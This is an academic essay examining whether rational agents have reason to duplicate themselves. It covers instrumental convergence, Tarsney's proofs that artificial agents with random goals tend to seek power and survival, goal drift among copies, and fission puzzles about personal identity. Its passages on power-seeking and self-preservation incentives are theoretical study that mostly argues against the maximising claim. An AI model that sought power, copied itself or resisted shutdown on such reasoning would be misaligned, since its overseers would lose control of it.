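One limitation of the test is that it counts any increase in probability, however small. In the task with independent chances of 0.5, having a million copies rather than four would raise the chance of success from 0.9375 to practically 1. This promotes the goal by Sharadin's definition, so the objection has to be that the gain is too small to justify making the extra copies. Sharadin also suspects that any reasons to acquire extreme resources are very weak.

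For goals that can be achieved in degrees, like Anna's tree planting, Sharadin considers judging actions by how closely the world comes to match the goal. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting 99% is a closer match than counting half. This makes copies look more useful until they have counted the whole beach, but he argues that it doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

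### Agents with random desires

Whether more copies help with most goals depends on what "most" means. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose results Thorstad uses, asks what we could expect an agent to do if we knew nothing about its desires. Gallow represents desires by scoring each complete history of the world on how well it satisfies the agent, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

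The scores are then drawn at random, under three conditions. Every history has the same average score. A score is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it. Knowing the score of one history doesn't help predict the score of any other.

Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent scores, each symmetric about the same average, and the weights add up to zero. The sum is therefore symmetric about zero and has an even chance of being positive. Gallow doesn't apply this result to duplication, but it would mean that an agent with random desires has no tendency to prefer a plan with ten copies to a plan with one.

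Even when any two acts are equally likely to be the better of the pair, some can be more likely than others to be the best of three or more. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later.

An act with four equally likely results is less often the best than an act with one certain result, because its expected utility is an average of four scores, while a single score can be very good or very bad. If the scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for the certain act and 0.5 for the act with four equally likely results.

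It isn't clear what these tendencies imply for copies, and Gallow doesn't say. Having ten Annas in the world would probably make the future harder to predict, which counts against making them. But together they would face more choices, which counts in favour. Gallow says he doesn't know which tendency would be stronger in decisions like this, where the two conflict.

He also shows that a tendency to keep choices open isn't a tendency to survive. Suppose a safe option ends a game, while a risky option has a one in six chance of killing the player but gives them another turn if they survive. Most possible plans start with the risk, because only one takes the safe option straight away. An agent with random desires will therefore usually take the risk.

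One objection to comparing whole plans in pairs is that it ignores the purpose of instrumental goals, which is to put oneself in a better position for later. For example, ten lamps stand in ten distant huts, and each Anna has time to reach one hut before dark and switch its lamp on or off. Anna alone can change one lamp or none, so she can produce 11 patterns of light, while ten Annas can produce all 1,024. That makes 1,035 possible results, counting the same pattern as different if a different number of Annas produced it. If each result gets a random score, drawn independently from the same distribution, the best one will involve ten Annas about 99% of the time. But any particular plan with ten Annas has only an even chance of beating any particular plan with one.

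So Gallow's result about pairs is correct, but it doesn't settle what Anna should do first. At the machine, she is choosing which set of plans to have available tomorrow. Gallow's own finding about later choices supports the objection, and the tendency he found against unpredictable acts doesn't apply, because nothing in the example is uncertain. The objection seems good to me, and it restores part of the case for copies.

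But this doesn't restore the case for making as many copies as possible. Nine Annas can produce 1,023 of the 1,024 patterns, and an eleventh Anna adds nothing. The example also exaggerates the value of control, because it scores similar patterns independently. Someone who loves having nine lamps lit is unlikely to hate having eight lit. If similar patterns have similar value, fewer Annas can get close enough to what she wants. Critics of Gallow's third condition make the same point about similar worlds in general.

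### Power as a wider set of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about. He doesn't need Gallow's assumption of independence. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no assignment of utilities to outcomes is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome, and each situation offers the agent a set of lotteries.

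One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some new ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful situation. The agent is practically certain to choose it if, whatever lottery the agent had before, it can now shift a little probability towards any outcome. It will even accept a risk of a bad outcome to reach that situation, if the risk is small enough.

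Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing. A living agent can also do nothing, so with some idealisation it has that lottery and others.

Tarsney doesn't extend the reasoning to copies, and it applies to them only when an idle copy leaves everything that matters to the goal exactly as it would have been without her. In that case ten copies are never worse than one, because ten Annas can do whatever one can while the other nine sit still. But idle Annas still eat, take up room and leave footprints on the island, and if Anna wants no duplicates in the world, their existence defeats her goal whatever they do. Even when idle copies don't affect the goal, the eleventh Anna in the lamp example offers no new lottery, so Anna has no reason to want her.

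Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and Tarsney shows that the options often can't be ranked by how much power they give an agent. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

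| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent who would be content with any outcome but one wants to prevent that outcome, while an agent who would be content with only one outcome wants to make it more likely. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what agents with random goals are likely to choose, unless we know more about how their goals arise.

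Anna faces the same difficulty if making copies uses up money. She could have ten Annas with a tenth of the money each, or one Anna with all of it. Ten might be better at watching a coast for fires, while one might be better at building a hospital. Tarsney doesn't discuss this case, but his result suggests that we can't say which choice gives her more power until we know what she wants. According to the maximising claim, she should choose the ten in either case.

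Tarsney thinks his results predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive. If making a huge number of copies were the only way to get it, nearly every agent would have a strong reason to make them, at least if doing so didn't sacrifice or risk too much. But the copies would be valuable as a means to that power, so any beyond the number needed to secure it would add almost nothing.

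### Persistence that follows from the goal

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers Gallow without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. He accepts that Gallow finds no general tendency towards self-preservation. But some goals take time and need the agent to keep working until the end. An agent that stops halfway achieves less of such a goal, whatever other agents may want, so Clark says that persistence is "supplied by the goal itself".

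This reply is sound but limited. Clark admits that the argument is close to being true by definition. He also concedes that it shows an incentive but not its strength, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do. The argument also doesn't cover goals that an agent can hand over to someone else, or can achieve by starting a process that continues without the agent. For example, a woman who wants an oak on the hill can plant an acorn, and the oak may grow even if she dies.

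Clark's argument concerns whether an agent continues to exist, not how many copies of it there are. Suppose Anna wants a lighthouse to stay lit for the next fifty years. If no one else will tend it, her goal requires that there always be an Anna to do so, but a replacement who takes over when the last one dies would serve just as well as the original. A spare or two would be sensible in case of accidents, but the goal doesn't require a hundred keepers, and having that many wouldn't make the light any brighter.

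## Whether copies go on serving the original's goals

A copy is useful to the original only if it wants the original's goal achieved as much as the original did. The influence argument assumes that a copy has the same goal, but copying guarantees only that the two would describe their goals in the same words.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries and those countries go to war, they want opposite things even though they state their belief in the same words. Similarly, if Anna wants pleasure for herself, her copy will want pleasure for the copy, which doesn't serve Anna's goal. But if Anna wants a disease cured, her copy will want the same disease cured and can help her from the start.

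The difference also arises for software. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) treats an agent's code as a type and each running instance as a token. It defines an agent as self-interested if all the information that determines its reward is private to its own body. Cloning such an agent produces two agents with identical code but separate interests, and neither can perfectly control the other.

### Two copies and one inheritance

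Suppose an aunt leaves 100 dollars to Anna and her copy to divide. If neither hires a lawyer, they get 50 dollars each. A lawyer costs 10 dollars. If only one of them hires a lawyer, she gets 80 dollars, or 70 after the fee, and the other gets 20. If both hire lawyers, they each get 50 dollars, or 40 after the fee.

| Who hires a lawyer | Upstairs Anna has | Downstairs Anna has | Together they have |
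|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Upstairs only | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Downstairs only | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If each Anna wants to be rich herself, hiring a lawyer leaves her better off whatever the other does, because 70 is more than 50 and 40 is more than 20. So both hire one, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If they instead want to pay for medical research, only the last column matters to them, so neither wastes money on a lawyer and they don't mind which of them holds the cheque.

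A selfish Anna would be worse off with the copy even if no lawyers were involved, because she would have to share 100 dollars that she could have kept for herself. With ten Annas, each would get 10 dollars. Another copy harms a goal like hers unless it brings in more than it takes. The researchers lose nothing by having a tenth member, but she adds no money to the fund, so she has to be useful in some other way.

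Indexical goals make copies rivals only when something they need is scarce. Ten Annas who each want to watch the sunset can all watch it, so they aren't rivals. But they aren't allies either, because none of them gets what she wants when another Anna sees it.

A copy can compete with the original for work, since jobs are often scarce and the two have the same qualifications. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers people who live as software after having their brains scanned. He imagines a contract lawyer deciding whether to accept a free copy of herself. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. The original might enjoy the company, but she would also have a new competitor for work. Hanson argues that if a few such lawyers were willing to go on making copies, wages would soon fall to nearly the lowest that any of them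 would accept.

Anna might try to prevent the rivalry before she makes the copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that if A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably do best if B and C care equally about each other. In an example from Armstrong, one copy could give up a chocolate so that another could have three. The night before, an Anna who cares equally about both copies would want the first to give it up, but by morning a selfish copy would rather eat it.

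So even a selfish Anna has a reason to make her copies less selfish. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will want to. His argument helps a defender of the maximising claim, but only for agents who can edit their own motives. The defender also has to give up the premise that copies inherit the original's goal, since Anna's copies would be useful to her because she had given them a different goal.

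### The coin and the ticket

Armstrong's theory describes how copies should choose when they care about one another to different degrees. His main case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, the second time with no memory of the first. In a variant with copies, a machine creates one copy on heads and two on tails, in separate, identical rooms. Nobody tells a copy how the coin landed or whether she is the only copy. Each can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the question is the most she should pay for it.

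It seems natural to start by asking how likely tails is, given that she has woken up in such a room. Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others answer 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Armstrong avoids the dispute. He argues that neither answer would settle the price anyway, because a copy must also decide what to make of the fact that any other copy will do the same as she does. His procedure for identical copies is roughly this:

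1. Use only the ordinary probability of the coin, 1/2 for each side.
2. Recognise that identical copies with the same information will all buy or all refuse.
3. For each of these two policies, work out the gains and losses on heads and on tails, counting them in whatever way the copy cares about them.
4. Choose the policy with the higher expected value.

Suppose the copies add up everyone's gains, either because they care equally about one another or because all the money goes to the same cause. If the price is x, one copy loses x on heads, and two copies gain 1 − x each on tails. The expected value of buying is

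½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive as long as x is below 2/3, so they should pay up to about 67 pence.

Copies who care about the average gain count the two winners on tails as one. For them, buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and the highest acceptable price is 50 pence. At 60 pence, those who add expect to gain 10 pence and those who average expect to lose 10 pence, although they agree on all the facts about the coin and the rooms.

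Armstrong defends these answers by appealing to consistency over time. If an original Anna knew about the experiment in advance and shared her copies' goals, she would want them to follow the rule that best serves those goals, and she would bind them to it if she could. He argues that it should make no difference if the machine creates the copies without an original, because a copy who had merely forgotten the original would have no reason to pay for a reminder before deciding.

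The figure of 2/3 assumes that every pound is equally useful to the cause. If the cause needed only one winner's profit, the second winner's profit would add nothing, and the highest price would fall to 1/2. So copies can share a goal completely and still gain nothing from one another's winnings.

The highest price that those who average will pay depends on whom they include. If they also average over Ω other people who don't take part, it is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). With no outsiders that is 1/2, with ten it is about 0.65, and with a planet's population it is very close to 2/3. Armstrong compares this with a known difficulty for average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. What that view recommends can also depend on which population is considered.

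### Two kinds of selfish copy

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. To show why, Armstrong names the copies Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one of them, with either equally likely, and if it lands tails, the machine creates both.

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person with her body, so she doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind, so if Snow White is the only copy, Beauty counts Snow White's losses as her own. On tails, neither kind of Beauty cares about the other copy.

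| World | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

Buying at price x is worth 1/2 − 3x/4 to the physically selfish Beauty, so she will pay up to 2/3, like the copies who add. It is worth 1/2 − x to the psychologically selfish Beauty, so she will pay up to 1/2, like the copies who average.

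The psychological version is rather odd, because Beauty treats Snow White as herself when Snow White is alone and as a stranger when they both exist. If having the right mind is enough to make someone Beauty, it is unclear why it should stop being enough when two people have it. Armstrong doesn't try to justify this. He uses the two versions to describe what an agent might want, and he would rather infer a concept of identity from people's preferences than the other way round.

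### What the prices say about making copies

Extending Armstrong's case shows that an agent who pays the higher price need not value having more copies. Suppose the machine creates nine copies on tails instead of two, and on heads it creates one of the nine at random. Copies who add will now pay up to 9/10, since nine of them win on tails and only one loses on heads. The physically selfish copy will also pay 9/10, because she has only a one in nine chance of being the loser on heads. The others will still pay 1/2.

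Suppose the ticket now costs 40 pence and the machine could create one more copy, who would exist only if the coin lands tails and would also buy a ticket.

| How the copies value one another | Highest price with nine on tails | Expected benefit of the extra copy |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains | 9/10 | 30 pence |
| Average over copies | 1/2 | 0 |
| Physically selfish | 9/10 | 0 |
| Psychologically selfish | 1/2 | 0 |

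An extra winner matters much only to copies who add up everyone's winnings. A physically selfish copy makes the same bets as they do but gains nothing from someone else's winnings. A copy who averages over a large population would see a small benefit, because an extra winner slightly raises the average.

Even those who add want extra copies only where the copies make a profit. An extra copy who existed only on heads would buy a losing ticket and cost them 20 pence on average. (These sums leave out any value in the copies' lives, which Mallah would add.) The maximising claim holds only if every agent values copies as described in the first row and is in a situation where each new copy brings in more than it loses.

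### Linked choices

The upstairs and downstairs Annas both hired lawyers because each took the other's decision as fixed. If they are still exactly alike and know it, each can reason that the other will decide as she does. Then either both hire lawyers and get 40 dollars each, or neither does and they get 50 each. Both should save the fee, even if neither cares at all about the other.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld adapts a larger game from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people must each choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives every other player $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But if all twenty defect they get $5 each, and if all twenty cooperate they get $38 each. Oesterheld thinks that players who reason alike should cooperate,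 because each player's choice is good evidence of what the others will choose. Hofstadter calls this superrationality.

Cooperating can be rational even if the players aren't exact copies. Let p be the probability that another player cooperates if Anna does, and q the probability that he cooperates if she doesn't. Her expected payoff is 38p dollars if she cooperates and 5 + 38q dollars if she defects, so she should cooperate if p − q is more than 5/38, or about 0.13. With exact copies, p − q is 1. The number of players also matters, since cooperating with N − 1 exact copies earns her 2(N − 1) dollars, which is more than 5 only if there are at least four players.

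A causal decision theorist will object that upstairs Anna's choice has no effect on whether downstairs Anna has hired a lawyer, and that hiring one gets upstairs Anna more money either way. Armstrong answers that even causal decision theorists would want other people, including their own future copies, to treat such choices as linked. This is convincing the night before, when Anna's training affects how both copies will think. It is less convincing to a copy who is already awake and has had no such training, because she can want everyone else to follow the policy without following it herself.

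For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong relies on what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true if both hold it. If two players in a game like the Annas' believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently isn't self-confirming, because it leads both to defect and so to choose alike. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory looks for self-confirming beliefs and acts on them with anyone who would do the same. He adds that this approach is incomplete without an agreed way of dividing the gains, because agents who differ may disagree about who should get most of them.

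When copies' choices are linked, each copy has a kind of influence that was not part of the argument for maximising. Anna can't cause a twin on a distant planet to give money to a hospital, but her giving is a sign that the twin gives too. If she wants hospitals to flourish everywhere, she may think of her decision as covering a great many gifts. But it also covers as many sacrifices, and she can't increase the number of twins.

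Linked choice also doesn't give a selfish Anna a general reason to make copies nearby. In Hofstadter's game, each extra cooperator is worth 2 dollars to every other player because the money comes from outside. But the aunt's 100 dollars stay the same however many Annas share them. Linked choice saves the Annas their legal fees, but each still gets half of what a lone Anna would have had.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects one argument that a selfish copy who doesn't know which copy she is has to serve them all. The argument is that she can't favour herself, since all the copies will adopt whatever strategy she does, so she might as well maximise their total winnings. In the paper's example, someone makes five copies of a sleeping person and randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year each copy gets food in proportion to her number, so they wake up with very different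 masses. Before learning anything about her body, each must bet on her number, and all five will bet alike.

If every correct bet pays the same, betting on 1 produces two winners and no other bet produces more than one. But the copy numbered 10 received ten eighteenths of the food, so a rule that counted copies by body mass, like David Albert's toy rule for branches, would favour betting on 10. To prefer 1, a copy has to decide that each body counts equally. Caring only about herself doesn't commit her to that or to caring about the total.

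### If everyone entered the lottery

Turchin uses linked choice to argue against Bob's lottery, in which Bob wakes up only if his ticket wins. He objects that causal and evidential decision theory ignore other agents who follow the same theory, and so recommend betrayal in games like the Annas'. His example is the lottery, which would leave the world empty if everyone played. He prefers Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which chooses the rule for responding to observations that is best overall across all possible histories of the world. He thinks this theory would reject the lottery.

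The complaint applies to causal decision theory but not to evidential decision theory. As Armstrong notes, two evidential decision theorists can cooperate if each thinks they will probably reach the same decision. So Bob doesn't need a new theory to take the other players into account.

Bob risks ending up nearly alone if each player has a separate draw. If a million people play and each has a one in ten chance of waking up, about 100,000 are left after one round, and a Bob who is still there after six rounds can expect about one other player to remain. This objection doesn't apply when the whole Earth shares Bob's fate, because everyone is still there in any world where he wakes up. Bob can also infer little from his own choice about the choices of people unlike him, nearly all of whom would refuse to play. He can infer a great deal about exact copies of himself, so ten Bobs in one town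 have more reason than one Bob to think about what happens if they all enter.

### Copies that grow apart

Two Annas begin with the same mind, but one may go to work in a hospice and the other in a laboratory. After ten years the first might care most about relieving pain, and the second about a vaccine. Their choices will also become less closely linked, and in Hofstadter's game a selfish copy would go back to defecting once p − q fell below 0.13.

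Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also suggests that having many copies could itself make them diverge, because a member of a million-copy family would try harder to be different, even in her values. He bases this on an analogy with identical twins, who he says differ more when they live together than when they grow up separately. This is weak evidence for a claim about a million people, but if he is right, an agent who makes more copies should expect each one to be less faithful to the original's goals.

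Copying can still serve the original goal even if some copies drift. Suppose each Anna has a 5% chance each year of losing her original goal for good, independently of the others. A single Anna has a 36% chance of still having it after 20 years. With ten Annas, the chance that at least one still has it is about 99%. On average, 3.6 keep it and 6.4 lose it. If those who lose it merely take up other interests, the ten serve the goal much better than one Anna would. But if more than about 56% of those who lose it turn against it, and each opponent cancels the work of one supporter, the ten do more harm than good on average, and adding copies increases the expected harm.

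Shulman describes a way to keep the values of people who live as software from drifting. An organisation could save a copy of a person whose loyalties it had tested thoroughly, start a new duplicate from it for each job, and delete the duplicate before experience could change its values. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members would accept this and are ready to sacrifice themselves for aims they all share.

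Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping copies' values the same could make them less productive. Workers who adapt to different tasks become better at them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single saved worker who is best on average may be worse at every particular task than a specialist in that task. He adds that agents with perfectly matching values can still coordinate badly. Two Annas who both want the vaccine might each assume that the other had ordered the glassware. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values, and that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they were created.

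Shulman's method also requires duplicates who don't mind deletion. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But he notes that the question was about a person's successor, whereas a duplicate deleted at the end of her shift leaves behind only other copies of her original. A duplicate who cares about her own future will try to escape, but duplicates who care only about their shared aim can all accept deletion. Shulman imagines a superorganism that loses 90% of its members in a war and regards this as no worse than routine deletion and replacement, because it can soon replace them. The copies who serve their original's goal most faithfully would therefore be the least concerned about how many of them survive.

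## Whether one can expect to be a particular copy

A duplicate who knows that her employer will delete her tonight may hope to wake up tomorrow as one of the others. If Anna cares about her own future experience, she needs to know whether this hope makes sense. Suppose ten women will wake with her memories, and only one will have a view of the sea. Anna knows what each of the ten will see. She would still like to know how likely she is to be the one with the view, and nothing about how the machine works seems to provide an answer.

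Goals about one's own future experience have been the main counterexample to the claim that maximising copies is rational whatever one's goals. This relies on the assumption that an agent knows which later experiences count as hers. The assumption raises no difficulty when she has only one continuer, but if she has ten and wants her future experience to be good, she has to specify whose experience that is and how to combine the good and bad days of several people.

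### Lefty and Righty

Philosophers approach the problem through fission, the division of one person into two. The best-known discussion is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) restate the argument in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* A surgeon divides your brain and puts each half into a body whose own brain no longer works. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both wake with your memories and character. You can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people. You can't be only one of them, because you are related to both in the same way. It seems to follow that you are neither.

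Yet this doesn't seem as bad as death. If Lefty's operation had been the only one to work, most people would say that you had survived with half a brain. Your relation to Lefty is the same when Righty's operation works too. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, says that this relation fails to be identity only because you also have it to someone else, and that it still contains what matters. He concludes that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, which one person can have with several later people, rather than identity.

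The argument assumes that the value of having a continuer doesn't depend on who else exists. Anyone who denies this has to accept the implausible claim that a successful operation in the next room could take away everything you had to look forward to without affecting Lefty at all.

David Lewis agreed with Parfit about continuity but wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity matters. In "Survival and Identity" he treated a person as a series of brief stages. On his view, two people already exist before the operation, and they share their early stages as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit objected that if Lefty dies soon afterwards and Righty lives for decades, Lefty doesn't get what he wanted, because the person who survives is someone else.

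Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the operation Lefty can't have a wish that is only about Lefty. The shared stage does the thinking for both men, so any wish it has belongs to both. The nearest thing to an ordinary wish to survive is therefore a plural wish, either the weak "let at least one of us survive" or the strong "let all of us survive". Lewis thinks people mainly have the weak wish. If they had the strong one, Righty's wish would also go unsatisfied, although he lives for decades and clearly has what matters in survival.

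As a test, Lewis describes an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber. A clinic records your mind from time to time, and after a fatal accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis says that if this would more or less satisfy you, or if your only worry is the new body, your wish to survive is mainly the weak one.

However, the scheme looks better before a recording than after it. Suppose a woman left the clinic an hour ago and now sees a lorry coming towards her. Lewis's argument about shared thoughts doesn't apply to her, because she no longer shares her stages with the person the clinic will wake. She can therefore want her own survival in particular, which the recording won't give her. Similarly, Anna might be satisfied tonight if one of ten copies survives, but in the morning each of the ten will want to be the one that survives.

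Other philosophers think what matters is keeping the same brain, or enough of it. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, attribute this view to Thomas Nagel and Peter Unger. If it is right, Anna's machine makes nine new women and leaves Anna as the tenth, and she can expect to be the one with her old brain. But this view still faces the problem of fission, because Lefty and Righty each have half of the original brain. *Bodily Identity* makes a similar point about whole bodies. Being cut in half, if both halves live on, is better than being destroyed, so even bodily survival can occur without identity.

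### Ten Annas, nine of whom die

Suppose the machine turns one Anna into ten tonight. A year later nine of them die painlessly in their sleep, and the tenth lives for forty years. Each year of life is worth 1 to whoever lives it. If Anna had not used the machine, she would have lived for forty years as one person.

To say how good this is for Anna tonight, we need to combine the values of ten lives, and Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss two ways to do it. The Prudential Total View adds up their values, which gives 40 + 9 = 49. The Prudential Average View treats the division like a lottery in which Anna has an equal chance of becoming each of the ten, which gives 49/10 = 4.9.

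The middle column of the table compares the outcome with one in which all ten live for forty years. The last column compares it with never using the machine.

| What matters to Anna tonight | Do the nine deaths cost her anything? | Was making ten better than staying one? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, if division destroys it | No, she had already ceased to exist | No, it was as bad as death |
| Keeping the same brain | Only if the woman with her brain is among the nine | No |
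| Having a continuer (Parfit) | No, the tenth has what matters | No, about equally good |
| That at least one survives (Lewis, weak wish) | No | No, equally good |
| That all survive (Lewis, strong wish) | Yes | No, worse |
| The average of the lives | Yes, the value falls from 40 to 4.9 | No, 4.9 against 40 |
| The sum of the lives | Yes, the value falls from 400 to 49 | Yes, 49 against 40 |

The entries for Parfit are based on his remark, which Kent noted, that division is about as good as ordinary survival. Ten copies are better than one only under the sum. Under the strong wish, making copies is risky because each extra Anna must also survive for the wish to come true.

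Anna could average year by year instead of life by life. The ten Annas of the first year have an average of 1, and so does the only Anna left in each later year, so the forty years are worth 40 and the nine deaths do not reduce that value. The two averages differ because Anna assumes a 90% chance of dying within a year if she averages by lives, but assumes she is certain to live for forty if she averages by years. None of the Annas will ever observe anything that could show which is right.

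The deaths look different to the nine Annas who die. In what Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a man will die within days, but a replica of him on Mars will live for another forty years. The two can talk to each other, and when the man pinches himself the replica feels nothing. Parfit nevertheless denies that the man's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death. Gustafsson and Kosonen take the stricter view that what matters in survival runs only forwards in time, so it doesn't hold between a person who walks away from a scan and replicas made from that scan later. The stricter view is more plausible for the nine Annas, who have lived separately for a year by the time they die. The tenth's survival doesn't make up for the thirty-nine years that each of them loses.

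### Why two continuers might be better than one

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that division is better for a person than ordinary survival, if all the resulting lives are good. If they are right, even someone who cares only about her own future has a reason to want more copies, and the main counterexample to the maximising claim disappears. The argument has four steps:

1. It is better for you if Lefty alone lives for forty years than if both operations fail. It would also be better than nothing if Righty alone lived for twenty.
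2. Now suppose Lefty lives for forty years and Righty for twenty. Your relation to Lefty is the same as if he were alone, and you also have a relation to Righty that is good for you. So this is at least as good as Lefty alone.
3. If Righty instead lives for forty years, things are better for him and no worse for Lefty, so this is better for you still.
4. So two continuers with forty years each are better for you than one.

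Step 2 is the doubtful one. Righty's twenty years would be worth having if Lefty didn't exist, but it doesn't follow that they are worth having in addition to Lefty's forty. Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that what matters in survival depends only on you and the continuer, so someone else's presence shouldn't make that survival less valuable. But a house key is very valuable to someone who has none and nearly worthless to someone who already has one, even though it fits the lock equally well in both cases. An agent with Lewis's weak wish values continuers in the same way, so Righty adds nothing once Lefty has satisfied the wish.

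Gustafsson and Kosonen use a similar argument in *Prudential Longtermism* to defend adding up the value of each copy's life. Suppose one copy of a person will live for four years. Adding a second copy who lives for one year seems no worse for the person. It then seems better if each copy lives for three years, since the second gains two years and the first loses only one. So two three-year lives are better for the person than one four-year life. By the same reasoning, any number of excellent lives is worse for a person than a large enough number of lives barely worth living. They accept this one-person version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

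They also discuss how forgetting weakens a person's link to her distant continuers. Suppose each year's self keeps a fraction w of the link to the self before it, and each year is worth 1. An endless life is then worth

w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w),

which is 9 if w is 0.9. Ten copies who live for only one year are worth 10 × 0.9, which is also 9. So for someone who adds up lives this way, eleven copies with a year each are better than one copy who lives for ever. Gustafsson and Kosonen expect that people who could live as software would therefore have a selfish reason to make more and more copies of themselves, and that each copy would have the same reason.

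This comes close to the maximising claim, but it applies only to people who add up their continuers' lives. On the main alternative, the Average View, three copies with lives worth 13, 1 and 1 are worth 5 to the original, while two copies with lives worth 13 and −1 are worth 6. So on this view it can be better to make one miserable copy than two who are glad to be alive. Lewis's weak wish, as it stands, gives no reason either to prefer making the miserable copy or to avoid it. A sensible selfish goal would have to give some weight to every continuer's suffering, but it needn't count every further good life as a gain.

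### A trillion temporary winners

Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes a case that causes trouble for the simple rule that Anna should set her expectations by counting copies. Under this rule, if one copy in ten has the view of the sea, she should expect that view with probability one in ten.

The person in his example is a conscious computer program, which can be paused, copied and restarted. He buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, with odds of a billion to one against winning, and pauses himself before the draw. If he loses, he wakes up. If he wins, the computer makes a trillion copies and wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy having won. It then merges them into one program, which continues running. The merge compares the copies bit by bit and keeps the result only if they all match.

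Counting copies and weighting them by measure gives the winners

10^−9 × 10^12 = 1,000,

and the loser about 1. So five seconds after the draw, the share of the total that belongs to winners is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. After the merger there is only one winner, and the share falls back to one in a billion. But everyone who has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen, and the merger is not something anyone could feel. If the gambler should expect to find himself a winner, it is hard to see why he should then expect to find himself a loser.

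Yudkowsky could accept the 99.9%, and expect to win and to go on having won. Someone with experience-directed goals would then have a strong reason to make copies, but only in outcomes he likes, and the copies would need to last only a few seconds. A commenter on the post asks whether a person who faces torture in an hour should make many copies who won't be tortured, so as to expect torture less. With 99 such copies the expectation would fall to 1%, yet one person would still be tortured. Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept a result that gives people something like psychic powers that nobody else could detect.

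When he put the problem to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that the gambler should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. On this view copies can improve a person's prospects only for as long as they exist. The difficulty is that expectations of this kind don't behave like probabilities. Since winners stay winners and losers stay losers, the ordinary rules give

P(won at 15 seconds) = 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999,

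and not one in a billion. A bookmaker could take advantage of this. Before the draw, the gambler might pay 90 pence for a bet that pays £1 at five seconds if he has won, and another 90 pence for one that pays £1 at fifteen seconds if he has lost. Only one of the bets can pay. If the winners' accounts merge along with the winners, he is 80 pence worse off whatever happens.

A more radical answer is that no one has a personal future. In five seconds there will be various people, some of them very like the gambler, but no thread connects him to any of them. Yudkowsky says that the gambler would then have no more reason to expect to be himself in five seconds than to be Britney Spears. Experience-directed goals would no longer concern any particular person's experience. Yudkowsky finds this answer hard to believe, because even a truly selfish person couldn't jump off a cliff confident that someone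 else would hit the ground.

Ehring (2021), in *What Matters in Survival*, defends a milder view, "Survival Nihilism". It holds that no relation to a future person gives anyone a basic reason for self-interested concern, although people generally have such concern and act on it. On this view, the gambler can go on wanting his continuer to be happy, but he can't justify the wish by pointing to some deeper relation between them.

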